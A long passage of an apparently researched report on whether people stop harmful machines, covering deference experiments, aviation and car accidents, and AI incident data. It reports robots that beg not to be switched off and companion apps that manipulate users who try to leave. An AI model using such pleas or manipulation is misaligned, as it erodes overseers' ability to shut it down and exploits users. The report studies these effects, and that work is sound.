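A mock fire also differs from a real one. Volunteers rated the emergency low for realism, according to Wagner, and few of them noticed the exit sign. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports the researchers' own suggestions that participants may have known they were safe, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the study. Real danger could change the result in either direction, since a frightened person might focus even more on the robot or might insist on leaving by a familiar door. Wagner accepts in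 *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that researchers cannot assume laboratory results will carry over to real emergencies.

Participants in one experiment didn't know they were being studied, so they weren't humouring the experimenter. Serena Booth and colleagues (2017) sent a robot to ask students to let it through a secure door. Wagner's slides report that 80% did so when the robot had an excuse. Fifteen students said afterwards that they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, but 13 of them had let it in. Most of them were probably right that a bomb was unlikely, but by the reasoning above even a small chance of one should outweigh the inconvenience of leaving a robot outside.

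Wagner's later work suggests that people don't follow robots in every situation. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) put participants in a simulated emergency where a robot pointed one way and a crowd of animated figures went another. When the robot gave no explanation, about 78% went with the crowd. Explanations made people more willing to follow the robot. Other people's behaviour, which kept Latané and Darley's participants sitting in a smoke-filled room, can apparently also outweigh a machine's instructions.

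In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues describe a virtual-reality version of earlier physical experiments, this time with a gunman. Before the attack, the robot encourages participants to roam, use any exit and leave it behind, so that nobody follows it merely because the simulation seems to require it. It also makes two navigation errors. When the shooting starts, it tries to lead participants towards a distant exit near the gunman and away from nearby exits that other characters have used to escape. The researchers say participants take the crisis seriously and behave much as people did in the physical experiments. They have begun adding a suit that uses electrical stimulation to make simulated injuries painful.

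People also defer to machines when another person's life is at stake. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants viewed ambiguous images, decided whether each showed enemies or civilians, and then heard a robot's opinion. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decisions more often than not. Its opinions were random, so participants had nothing to gain by deferring to them, though they had no easy way to discover that.

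### Algorithm aversion

In other experiments, people abandoned machines too readily. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this *algorithm aversion* in a 2015 paper. In several of their experiments, participants used information from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done, and a statistical model did the same. Participants then chose whether to stake a bonus on their own forecasts or on the model's. The human forecasts contained 15% to 29% more error, but participants who had watched the model make predictions, and therefore mistakes, were much less likely to choose it than those who had not, and many rejected it even after seeing it outperform them.

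Dietvorst and his colleagues later found that people were far more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. People also don't usually start out averse to algorithms. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) had people make numerical estimates and then revise them after receiving advice. People moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people.

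Studies of guide robots have found both deference and distrust. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked people to find their way through a virtual maze with or without a robot's help. According to GTRI, people in such simulations did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, but people in the smoky building followed one. GTRI's researchers suggest that time pressure led people to see the robot as an authority figure.

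The two literatures also measure different decisions. Dietvorst's participants saw a record of the model's errors and then chose whether to rely on it, with no other task to distract them. Skitka's students didn't choose whether to use the aid, which was running from the start. They also had a joystick to manage, and ignoring a prompt took extra effort. Someone can say they distrust a machine when asked, yet still defer to it when they are busy. All six people in the dark-room variant said afterwards that they wouldn't trust the robot again, but only two had walked out by the exit.

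If this is right, we should expect people to fail to stop a machine when they should, while it is running and they have other work to do, and then to withdraw it needlessly once its failure is public and someone calls a meeting. Surveys in which people say they distrust AI would also be weak evidence that they would stop it.

### Faulty advice from language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose on almost any subject, and users often have no source that is always right to check it against. In several recent experiments, researchers planted errors in that advice.

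*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan received six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for doctors who received sound advice. All of the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training and were free to ignore the advice. No group worked without advice, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice.

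In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave 1,372 participants reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Some worked alone, and others could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to give either correct or incorrect answers. In the first of three experiments, people with the assistant were about 25 percentage points more accurate than those working alone when it was right, and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Access to the assistant raised people's confidence even when it misled them. Paying participants for correct answers and telling them how they were doing reduced the harm from the assistant's wrong answers but did not eliminate it.

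On those figures, having the assistant improves average accuracy as long as it is right more than 37.5% of the time, since 0.375 × 25 equals 0.625 × 15. This low threshold helps explain why people get into the habit of asking. But average accuracy matters less where a single wrong answer does serious damage.

The form of an answer also affects how much people rely on it. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Participants relied more on the model's answers, right or wrong, when it added an explanation. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself. People therefore seem most likely to rely on a wrong answer when it comes with a coherent but mistaken explanation.

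In all three studies, people decided whether to accept an answer, and none had to stop a system. The results are still indirectly relevant to shutdown. If someone asks a language model whether an automated process is behaving normally and accepts a mistaken yes, she no longer has a reason to intervene.

### Robots that object

A few experimenters have tested whether a person who has decided to switch a machine off, and can reach the control, will hesitate if the machine asks him not to.

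In *Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!* (2007), Christoph Bartneck and colleagues had people play a guessing game with the iCat, a desktop robot with a cat's face. The robot played well or badly, and behaved agreeably or disagreeably. The experimenter then told each player that switching the robot off would permanently erase its memory and personality, and asked them to do it by turning a dial. As the player turned the dial, the robot begged to stay on and its speech slowed down. Everyone switched it off, but people took roughly 35 seconds with the intelligent, agreeable robot, compared with 12 with the unintelligent, disagreeable one.

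Aike Horstmann and colleagues (2018) found that some people left a robot on when it objected to being switched off. Participants worked through tasks with Nao, a small humanoid robot, and then heard that they could switch it off if they wanted to. In a comparison group of 42, the robot made no objection and everyone switched it off. For the other 43, the robot objected and said that it was afraid of the dark. Thirteen of them left it on, and the other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as the comparison group. Those who left it on said, among other things, that they felt sorry for the robot or that it had asked them not to switch it off.

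The difference between 13 and zero is too large to attribute to chance. But Horstmann's instruction made switching off optional, and nothing depended on it, so mild pity or simple courtesy would be enough to make someone leave the robot on. Bartneck's participants were told to switch the robot off, and they all did. Neither experiment involved a robot that was hurting anyone, which would give people a much stronger reason to switch it off.

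Friendliness did not clearly cause the hesitation either. Horstmann's participants took longest to switch off a robot that had been businesslike until it suddenly objected, and the researchers suggest that the surprise gave people more to think about. Bartneck, by contrast, found the longest delays with the more agreeable robot.

In a related experiment, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz (2014) had people order a robot to knock down a tower of cans it had just built. The robot protested and then appeared distressed, and some people gave up and let the tower stand. These experiments support the general finding that a robot's objections sway people, but they used different robots, tasks and pleas, so none closely replicates another.

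Companies have found commercial uses for the same reaction. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that more than a third of the farewells they collected from six popular companion apps drew a manipulative reply, such as an appeal to guilt or a hint at something the user would miss. In experiments, such replies increased people's activity in the chat after they said goodbye by up to fourteen times. Curiosity and anger kept people in the conversation more than enjoyment did. Leaving a chat is far less final than switching a system off, but these replies delayed people who had already decided to leave.

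### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

People can also become attached to a system that makes no plea. OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Users protested immediately, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Some missed a tool that suited their work, while others described losing a friend or partner. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers.

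In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, adding that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. ChatGPT has so many users that this could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Users campaigned and signed petitions again, but this time the company went ahead.

Huiqian Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts on X from the 2025 protest. In about 27% of them, users expressed a relationship with the model, for example by treating it as a companion, and in about 13% they described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. Many also objected that OpenAI gave them no choice about the change. People who post under a campaign hashtag are probably more attached to the model than the average user, so these proportions describe only the protesters.

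The model they were defending had drawn serious complaints. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. Several families later sued the company, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to a relative's suicide. OpenAI disputes this. If the families are right, the warmth that some users fought to keep was part of what harmed others. A user who finds the model comforting sees none of that harm in her own conversations, so she has good reason to think that withdrawing it would be needless.

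OpenAI first tried to remove the model as part of a product launch, so we can't tell from its retreat how it would have responded to protests against an urgent safety shutdown. The users had no control over the model and could only complain in public and threaten to cancel their subscriptions, but that was enough to keep it running for another six months.

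## What have people done when a machine they were operating endangered them?

Experiments on deference seldom put anyone in real danger. Accident investigators study people who were, in cases involving cars, airliners, driver-assistance systems and industrial robots, and reconstruct what happened from data recorders, wreckage and witnesses. The people who noticed the danger usually tried to counteract the machine, though often with the wrong control. Many others noticed the danger too late or not at all. In several cases, someone else had encountered the same fault or obstacle shortly before and escaped unhurt.

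### Cars that would not slow down

On 29 August 2009 Mark Saylor, a California Highway Patrol officer, was driving a Lexus ES 350 on loan from a dealer when it sped up and would not slow down. One of his passengers phoned 911 and said the car had no brakes. The crash killed Saylor, his wife, their young daughter and his brother-in-law. *Update Report* (2014), by the private consultancy Safety Research & Strategies, counts eight earlier federal investigations of sudden acceleration in cars made by Toyota, which owns Lexus, and only two limited recalls.

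Investigators concluded that a floor mat of the wrong type had trapped the accelerator. Saylor clearly knew that the car was out of control, and heat damage to the brakes showed that he had used them hard. But brakes can lose most of their power assistance at full throttle, because the engine stops replenishing the vacuum that provides it and each new push on the pedal uses up some of what is left. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had found in a 2007 test of an ES 350 that with the throttle stuck open, a driver might have to press the brake with more than 150 pounds of force, compared with about 30 normally.

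Shifting into neutral or turning the engine off with the start button would also have cut power to the wheels. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, explained after the crash that a quick push of the button turned the engine off when the car was in park, but the driver had to hold it down for three seconds when the car was moving. At 100 miles per hour, a car travels 440 feet in that time. A driver who only jabs at the button gets no response and may reasonably conclude that it doesn't work.

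Toyota's delay was meant to prevent a passenger from cutting the engine by knocking the button at speed, but it also made it more likely that a driver who needed to stop the engine would fail to. In its 2007 investigation, NHTSA advised people whose cars had such buttons to make sure they understood them. That was sensible advice for owners but less useful for someone in a borrowed car, as Saylor was.

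Nobody knows whether Saylor tried the button or the gear lever, but the car could be stopped. San Diego County sheriff's investigators learned that the accelerator had stuck on another customer who borrowed the same Lexus a few days earlier. He braked, shifted into neutral and pulled over, found the mat on top of the pedal, and mentioned it when he returned the car. Saylor, a trained police driver, noticed the danger, blamed the car and acted, but he didn't find a control that would stop it in time.

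In many other reports of sudden acceleration, the driver was probably pressing the accelerator instead of the brake. Automotive Fleet reported in 2011 that engineers from NHTSA and NASA had looked for an electronic fault that could open the throttle by itself and found none, and that the only mechanical causes they found were sticking or trapped pedals. NHTSA had also read the data recorders of 58 crashed Toyotas whose drivers reported sudden acceleration, and 35 showed no braking at all. The US Department of Transportation announced research into whether better pedal design could make drivers less likely to press the wrong pedal.

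A driver who presses the accelerator thinking it is the brake will feel the car surge when she tries to stop. She would naturally conclude that the brakes have failed and press harder. She has noticed the danger and decided to act, and the brake works, but she has misidentified the cause. Lifting her foot would end the emergency, but she probably wouldn't think of it.

NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) found no proof of an electronic cause but cautioned that this did not rule one out. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash after a software expert testified that a fault in the code could have caused it. The data recorders take their readings from the car's own electronics, which weakens them as evidence against an electronic fault. Still, pedal error requires no undiscovered defect, and it explains why so many drivers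 remembered braking when there was no trace of it.

### Three flights of the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tend to push the nose up. Boeing therefore added a program called MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed it down by tilting the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. On three flights in 2018 and 2019, the left-hand sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, although the aeroplanes were in no danger of stalling.

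According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the pilots could override MCAS with switches on the control wheel, which tilted the stabilizer back electrically. If the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS would start again five seconds later. The pilots could also disable MCAS by moving two cutout switches that disconnected the stabilizer's electric motor, after which they had to adjust the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand.

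A Lion Air crew flying to Jakarta on 28 October 2018 met the problem first. A stall warning shook the captain's control column for the whole flight, and the speed and altitude displays on the two sides of the cockpit showed different values. The crew countered MCAS several times before they realised that the aeroplane was adjusting its own stabilizer. The captain then used the cutout switches to turn off the stabilizer motor, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and turned it off again. The crew continued to Jakarta and landed safely.

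The captain identified the faulty system by switching the motor off, on and off again. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit also helped him.

The next crew did not benefit from what the captain had learned. After landing, he told an engineer about the disagreeing displays and a warning light. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that he had not recorded the shaking column or his use of the cutout procedure. The aeroplane took off again the next morning as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered the pushes with the switches on the control wheel, but did not fully counter the last few. All 189 people on board died.

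The Lion Air pilots had minutes rather than seconds to respond, and the cutout switches were within reach. They repeatedly overrode MCAS, but AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* notes that they never used the switches to disable it.

Part of the reason is that the pilots had little chance of working out what was going wrong. According to The Jakarta Post (2019), Indonesia's investigators found that the lack of guidance on MCAS in the flight manual and in training had made it harder for crews to respond. The existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer would have worked, but Boeing expected pilots to recognise a runaway by its *continuous* movement. MCAS moved the stabilizer for up to about ten seconds and then stopped. Each time the pilots countered it, the aeroplane briefly seemed to be under control again, which hid the need for a stronger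 response.

After that crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told 737 MAX pilots to use the runaway-stabilizer procedure. On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa, the aeroplane's left-hand sensor began reading 59 degrees higher than the right-hand one. MCAS pushed the nose down twice. The captain partly countered the first push and fully countered the second. The pilots discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data indicate that they then used them. This disabled MCAS, but the stabilizer was still tilted nose-down, so they had to keep pulling back on the control column to hold the aeroplane level.

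The cutout switches had disconnected the pilots' electric control of the stabilizer along with MCAS, leaving only the hand wheel. The preliminary investigation indicated that the pilots tried the wheel but could not turn it. The engines were still near take-off power, and the faster the aeroplane flew, the harder the air pressed on the stabilizer. The flight recorder shows two brief electric adjustments about 32 seconds before impact, so somebody had probably reconnected the stabilizer's motor. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aeroplane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

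The crew had noticed the problem, identified the cause well enough and used the right switches, which worked as Boeing had designed them to. But stopping the faulty program did not make the 737 safe, because its stabilizer was still tilted nose-down. The pilots needed to level the stabilizer electrically before they cut the motor. Boeing's bulletin after the Lion Air crash mentioned in a note that they could do this.

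According to the NTSB, Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabilizer, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and follow the procedures they had memorised. On that basis, Boeing classed unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". A higher classification would have brought stricter design requirements.

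The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) says that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. It also found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

The recorded flights look more like that test than like the assumption. On Lion Air 610, the first push lasted ten seconds, and the crew used the switches on the control wheel only after it ended. On the Ethiopian flight, it lasted nine seconds, and the captain began to counter it about three seconds later, roughly 12 seconds after it started. The pilots may have pulled on the column sooner, but that does not move the stabilizer back, and the assessment assumed that they would promptly move it back as well.

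The NTSB mainly criticized how Boeing had tested the assumption. In simulator tests with pilots, Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that would cause this in practice, so the pilots did not have to deal with a shaking column or disagreeing displays. On all three real flights, the sensor that set off MCAS also caused those distractions. Flight Safety Foundation quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, on the difference between the assumptions used in certification and how crews behaved when several alarms sounded at once.

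A procedure existed, but only one crew out of three, that of 28 October, used the cutout switches in time to save the aeroplane, and they had a third pilot with them. The accident crews did make mistakes, but the 28 October flight is weak evidence that they should have managed the procedure. Indonesia's investigators called the assumptions "consistent with current industry guidelines", so other manufacturers could have been making the same mistake.

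### Drivers who were supposed to be watching

Saylor and the airline pilots knew within seconds that something was badly wrong. People who supervise a car that mostly drives itself often don't.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at 45 miles per hour with an operator in the driver's seat. It hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The operator had been looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

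The operator could have stopped the car with the brake pedal. At 45 miles per hour, a car travels about 370 feet in 5.6 seconds, and a driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard can stop in roughly half that distance. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least hit her at a lower speed.

Uber had removed most of the safeguards that might have made up for an inattentive operator. It switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its system was driving. Uber's system could not brake in an emergency to soften a crash, because Uber relied on the operator to do that. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), Uber had also cut the number of people supervising each test car from two to one. The NTSB blamed the crash mainly on the operator's distraction,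 which it called a typical effect of automation complacency, but it also blamed Uber for doing too little to prevent that complacency.

Most evidence on ordinary drivers concerns systems that steer and control speed while the driver must watch the road. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the largest investigation of such a system, Tesla's Autopilot. The agency reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. Among those it studied in detail, it found 143 in which the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. For 109 of these, it could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

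| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

For 135 incidents, NHTSA could also tell how the driver had responded. The driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all in 82% of them, and steered that late or not at all in 78%.

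Tesla's safeguard was to check that drivers kept their hands on the wheel. An earlier stage of the investigation concerned crashes into emergency vehicles, and Fortune (2022) reported that in many of these the drivers did have their hands on the wheel. Where there was video, drivers should have been able to see the vehicles for an average of eight seconds. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. Tesla's check covered only the fifth step in stopping a machine, having a hand on the control, which achieves little if the driver has missed the first step.

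Some drivers overrode the machine without knowing it. NHTSA found 55 crashes in which a driver had apparently nudged the wheel hard enough to cancel the automatic steering while the cruise control maintained the car's speed. In 43 cases, the car crashed within five seconds. NHTSA noted that competing systems suspended the steering assistance after a nudge and then resumed it, whereas Tesla's shut it off.

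Tesla recalled the affected cars in December 2023 to strengthen the checks on drivers, so these figures describe the system before that change. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings had been insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision.

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a crash in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda that had stopped in its lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at about 75 miles per hour at night with BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, in control. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in plain view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds, but neither the Ford's driver nor BlueCruise braked or steered away.

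The Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. Twenty-nine seconds before the crash, and again eight seconds before it, the car warned him with a sound and a message to look at the road. At the second warning he had almost 900 feet left. Stopping from 75 miles per hour takes roughly 400 feet, including a second and a half to react, so he could have stopped in time if he had looked up and kept looking. In the last five seconds he looked mostly at the screen, with a few brief glances at the road, the last for 0.2 seconds.

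Ford's monitoring system classed him as attentive throughout those five seconds. Even a brief glance at the road restarted its timer, so a driver who kept glancing up could avoid a warning while seeing almost nothing.

The driver of a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford had come upon the same stopped Honda and swerved around it. She had no special warning and said afterwards that she had encountered the car suddenly. The comparison is imperfect because a driver's attention varies from minute to minute whether or not a machine is steering, but it does show that an ordinary person could see the obstacle in time to avoid it. The Honda's driver was probably very drunk, which may be why the car was there. The NTSB concluded that the Ford's driver was distracted by the screen and relied too much on the automation.

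In another BlueCruise crash a week later, in Philadelphia, a car ahead of the Ford also swerved round the stopped vehicles, but its driver then lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford's driver was impaired and doing 72 miles per hour in a 45 zone. The automation was only one of several problems, so this crash is weaker evidence of how supervising a machine affects people.

The newest federal investigation concerns drivers who depend on the car to warn them. In March 2026 NHTSA (2026) upgraded its inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which is more capable than Autopilot but still requires supervision. The agency is examining whether the system can detect when poor visibility has degraded its cameras' view, and whether it then alerts the driver early enough for them to respond. CBT News reports that NHTSA had identified nine crashes, up from four at first, in which the system missed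 common conditions that affected visibility or failed to give a timely alert. Drivers can see fog for themselves, but they can't see what the cameras are missing. Until the car alerts them, they may have no reason to think the system is working less well than it did on earlier drives.

### Robots that looked switched off

Unlike most of the people in the cars and aeroplanes, whose machines were already moving, many workers killed by industrial robots had approached the robot while it was standing still.

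*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths involving robots in federal records of workplace deaths. In 32 cases, a robot moving under its own power struck or otherwise touched the victim. At least 24 victims died during maintenance. The records describe the task for 17 of them, and 12 of those 17 were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

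A robot that has jammed or is waiting for a sensor signal can look exactly like one that is switched off, and clearing the jam or cleaning the sensor may restart it. Layne describes a worker who was trying to remove debris from a driverless forklift when it reactivated and crushed him, and another who was on top of a robot looking for tools when the moulding machine began its cycle. In a third case, someone unintentionally tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck the victim.

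These workers had nothing to notice until the machine moved, and by then there was little time. A robot arm travelling at two metres per second covers half a metre in a quarter of a second, roughly the time a person takes to react to a signal they are expecting. Finding and pressing a button takes longer, so an emergency stop could have done little to prevent the first blow, even at arm's length. Isolating the robot from its power supply and locking it in that state would have worked, but the worker had to do this before going in. The failure was in the decision to act, which the worker had to make when nothing seemed to require action.

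In 1984, for example, a worker entered the enclosure of a die-casting robot without shutting down the power, and the arm struck him. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986) presented a case of this kind in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* as the first publicly documented robot death in the country, although Layne dates the first to 1979. The records seldom include a worker's reason for leaving the power on. One plausible reason is that a full shutdown and restart can take far longer than pulling out a stuck part, and a worker may have skipped it many times without being hurt.

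A stop button matters more after contact, if the machine pins someone or keeps moving. The victim will then have difficulty pressing it, so someone else has to know that something is wrong. In the 1979 death, at a car plant, a robot arm that retrieved parts struck a worker and kept running, and nobody found him for another 30 minutes.

It would be useful to know how many victims had a stop within reach and how many tried to press it. Layne recorded the type of robot, whether it was fixed or mobile, whether the file mentioned a cage, and whether maintenance was under way, but not the position of the stop. The deaths during maintenance suggest that many victims were inside or on top of equipment whose main controls were elsewhere, though this is an inference. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, which analysed severe injuries that employers reported to the federal safety agency, calls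 for more structured and detailed accounts in those reports. It also recommends guards that can detect a single hand or finger, and measures to limit finger amputations after contact, which would help people who have no time to stop the machine.

### What the accident files leave out

Fatal accident files leave out drivers who brake in time, which limits what all of these figures can show. Suppose 10,000 drivers using Autopilot each come upon a stopped car, and 9,900 avoid it while 100 crash. If 82 of those 100 braked late or not at all, the crash files would show 82% of drivers braking late or not at all, even though 99% of all the drivers avoided the car. NHTSA's 82% describes only how drivers who crashed had responded, so it could be compatible with a very high overall success rate or a poor one.

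The files also miss some of the failures. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, when an employee saw the driver's post in an online forum. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Markey, Tesla's published figures count a crash as involving Full Self-Driving only if the system was active at impact or within the five seconds before it. If a driver took control six seconds before a crash and failed to prevent it, the crash would not be counted. In NHTSA's older Autopilot data, up to 12 of the 55 crashes after an accidental override would have fallen outside such a window. Robot injuries are also hard to count. According to NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, they have no standard classification, so investigators in Washington state search injury records for keywords.

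A few sources record people successfully stopping a machine. California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, in which the system hands back control or the test driver takes it. Waymo reported about 110 in 1.45 million miles in 2019, or one every 13,000 miles. These reports have the opposite gap from the crash files, because they omit the times a driver should have taken over but didn't. If the Tempe operator had spent an evening watching her phone and met no one in the road, the reports would have shown no problem. The companies also employed these drivers to intervene, and decided themselves which interventions to report.

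Pilots can report near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA. In November 2018 two American crews reported that the nose of their 737 MAX had dropped just after they switched on the autopilot. They switched it off, and the flights continued normally. MCAS works only when the autopilot is off, so something else was probably responsible, but the crews disabled the system they suspected, as the accident crews had needed to do. Because reporting is voluntary, we cannot tell from two reports how many other crews did the same, or how many struggled for longer and did not report it.

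Complaints from drivers can serve a similar purpose. NHTSA investigated reports that Teslas were slowing sharply at speed with nothing in front of them. It closed the inquiry because the hazard to drivers appeared low, but said that this did not rule out a defect. Presumably many of those drivers pressed the accelerator and drove on. The complaints show that the cars often erred without crashing, but they do not measure how well drivers corrected the errors.

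The most direct evidence comes from filming people as they drive. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Lex Fridman and colleagues, 2019) studied nearly 19,000 occasions on which drivers took over from Autopilot in their own cars. Many of these were responses to difficult situations, and the paper concluded that the drivers had stayed alert enough to handle them. However, the drivers had volunteered and knew they were being filmed. They were also using an early version of the system, whose frequent mistakes gave them good reason to pay attention. Drivers using a more reliable system would have to take over less often and would get less practice.

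## How often are harmful AI systems stopped, and by whom?

Perez looked for cases in which AI systems of any kind were stopped, from driverless taxis to chatbots to software that helps judges decide on bail, whereas accident investigators usually study one kind of machine at a time. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms that a nonprofit maintains. Its editors include an event if someone alleges that an AI system harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment, and if the event would not have happened without the system.

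### Sorting 1,400 incidents

The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop his coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400. Each model read the database's summary of an incident and up to eight reports about it, without access to the other model's answers. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. For each of these, the classifications covered what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether stopping it would have been feasible.

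In 972 of the 1,213 incidents (80%), nothing stopped the system. Under Perez's rules, an apology, an internal review, a later software fix or a lawsuit did not count as a stop, and neither did withdrawing a system after the harm was complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and resumed its patrol once the way was clear. The mall docked its robots within days, but the incident still counts as one with no stop.

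The other 241 incidents break down as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a regulator or government | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting the system off | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cutoff inside the system, in real time | 32 | 13% |

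Only the 32 technical cutoffs resemble the popular idea of a kill switch. Most stops came from institutions, which take time to act. Microsoft needed up to a day to take its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 after it began posting racist messages. American regulators grounded the 737 MAX more than four months after the first of its two crashes. Courts can be even slower, as in 2019, when an Australian court set aside a debt raised by the government's automated "robodebt" system after the government had already stopped raising debts that way.

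The rule about late withdrawals is hard to apply consistently. Perez counts Uber's 2018 suspension of its self-driving tests, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, as a stop. He does not count the mall's withdrawal of its robots, although both organisations ended a continuing deployment after the harm was done. The 80% figure would fall if every prompt withdrawal counted as a stop. It would rise if none did, because Uber's suspension would no longer count, and perhaps the grounding of the 737 MAX wouldn't either.

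The 972 incidents also differ in how much time people had to stop the system. In one, a fatal crash in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras had not distinguished from a bright sky, leaving no time for a group to meet and decide what to do. In another, American courts used COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, for years while researchers and litigants documented its errors.

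### Missing authority and missing technology

Perez found no incident in which stopping the system would have been impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents (35%), somebody could have used an existing switch or legal power but did not. In the other 632 (65%), somebody would first have had to create part of the means to stop the system.

In 506 of those 632 incidents, the missing part was legal or institutional. The technology to stop the system existed, but nobody had the authority to require its use. Perez gives COMPAS as an example. In the other 126, the missing part was technical. The Tesla, for example, needed a better way to detect the trailer.

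The boundary between an unused stop and a missing one is blurry. If a company could switch off its own system but had no legal duty to do so, one coder might class the stop as available but unused, while another might class it as missing because nobody could make the company act. The two models' classifications differed on this boundary in 273 of the 972 incidents, and where no other rule settled the matter, Perez classed the stop as available. COMPAS could be classed either way. The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the program in 2016 and let judges keep using it, with cautions, so one could argue that a court had the power to halt it there and declined.

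The balance between legal and technical gaps reverses for physical harm and for the most autonomous systems:

| Incidents in which a stop was possible but absent | Legal or institutional gap | Technical gap | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *By type of harm* | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| *By autonomy* | | | |
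| Non-agentic tools | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Perez uses "agentic" in much the same sense as "AI agent", but he includes self-driving cars and patrol robots as well as software. Of the 30 technical gaps among agentic systems, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents, so the reversal is better evidence about cars than about AI agents that browse the web or manage files. Of the 51 technical gaps in cases of physical harm, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. Perez did not plan this breakdown and calls it exploratory, but the differences are too large to be due to chance.

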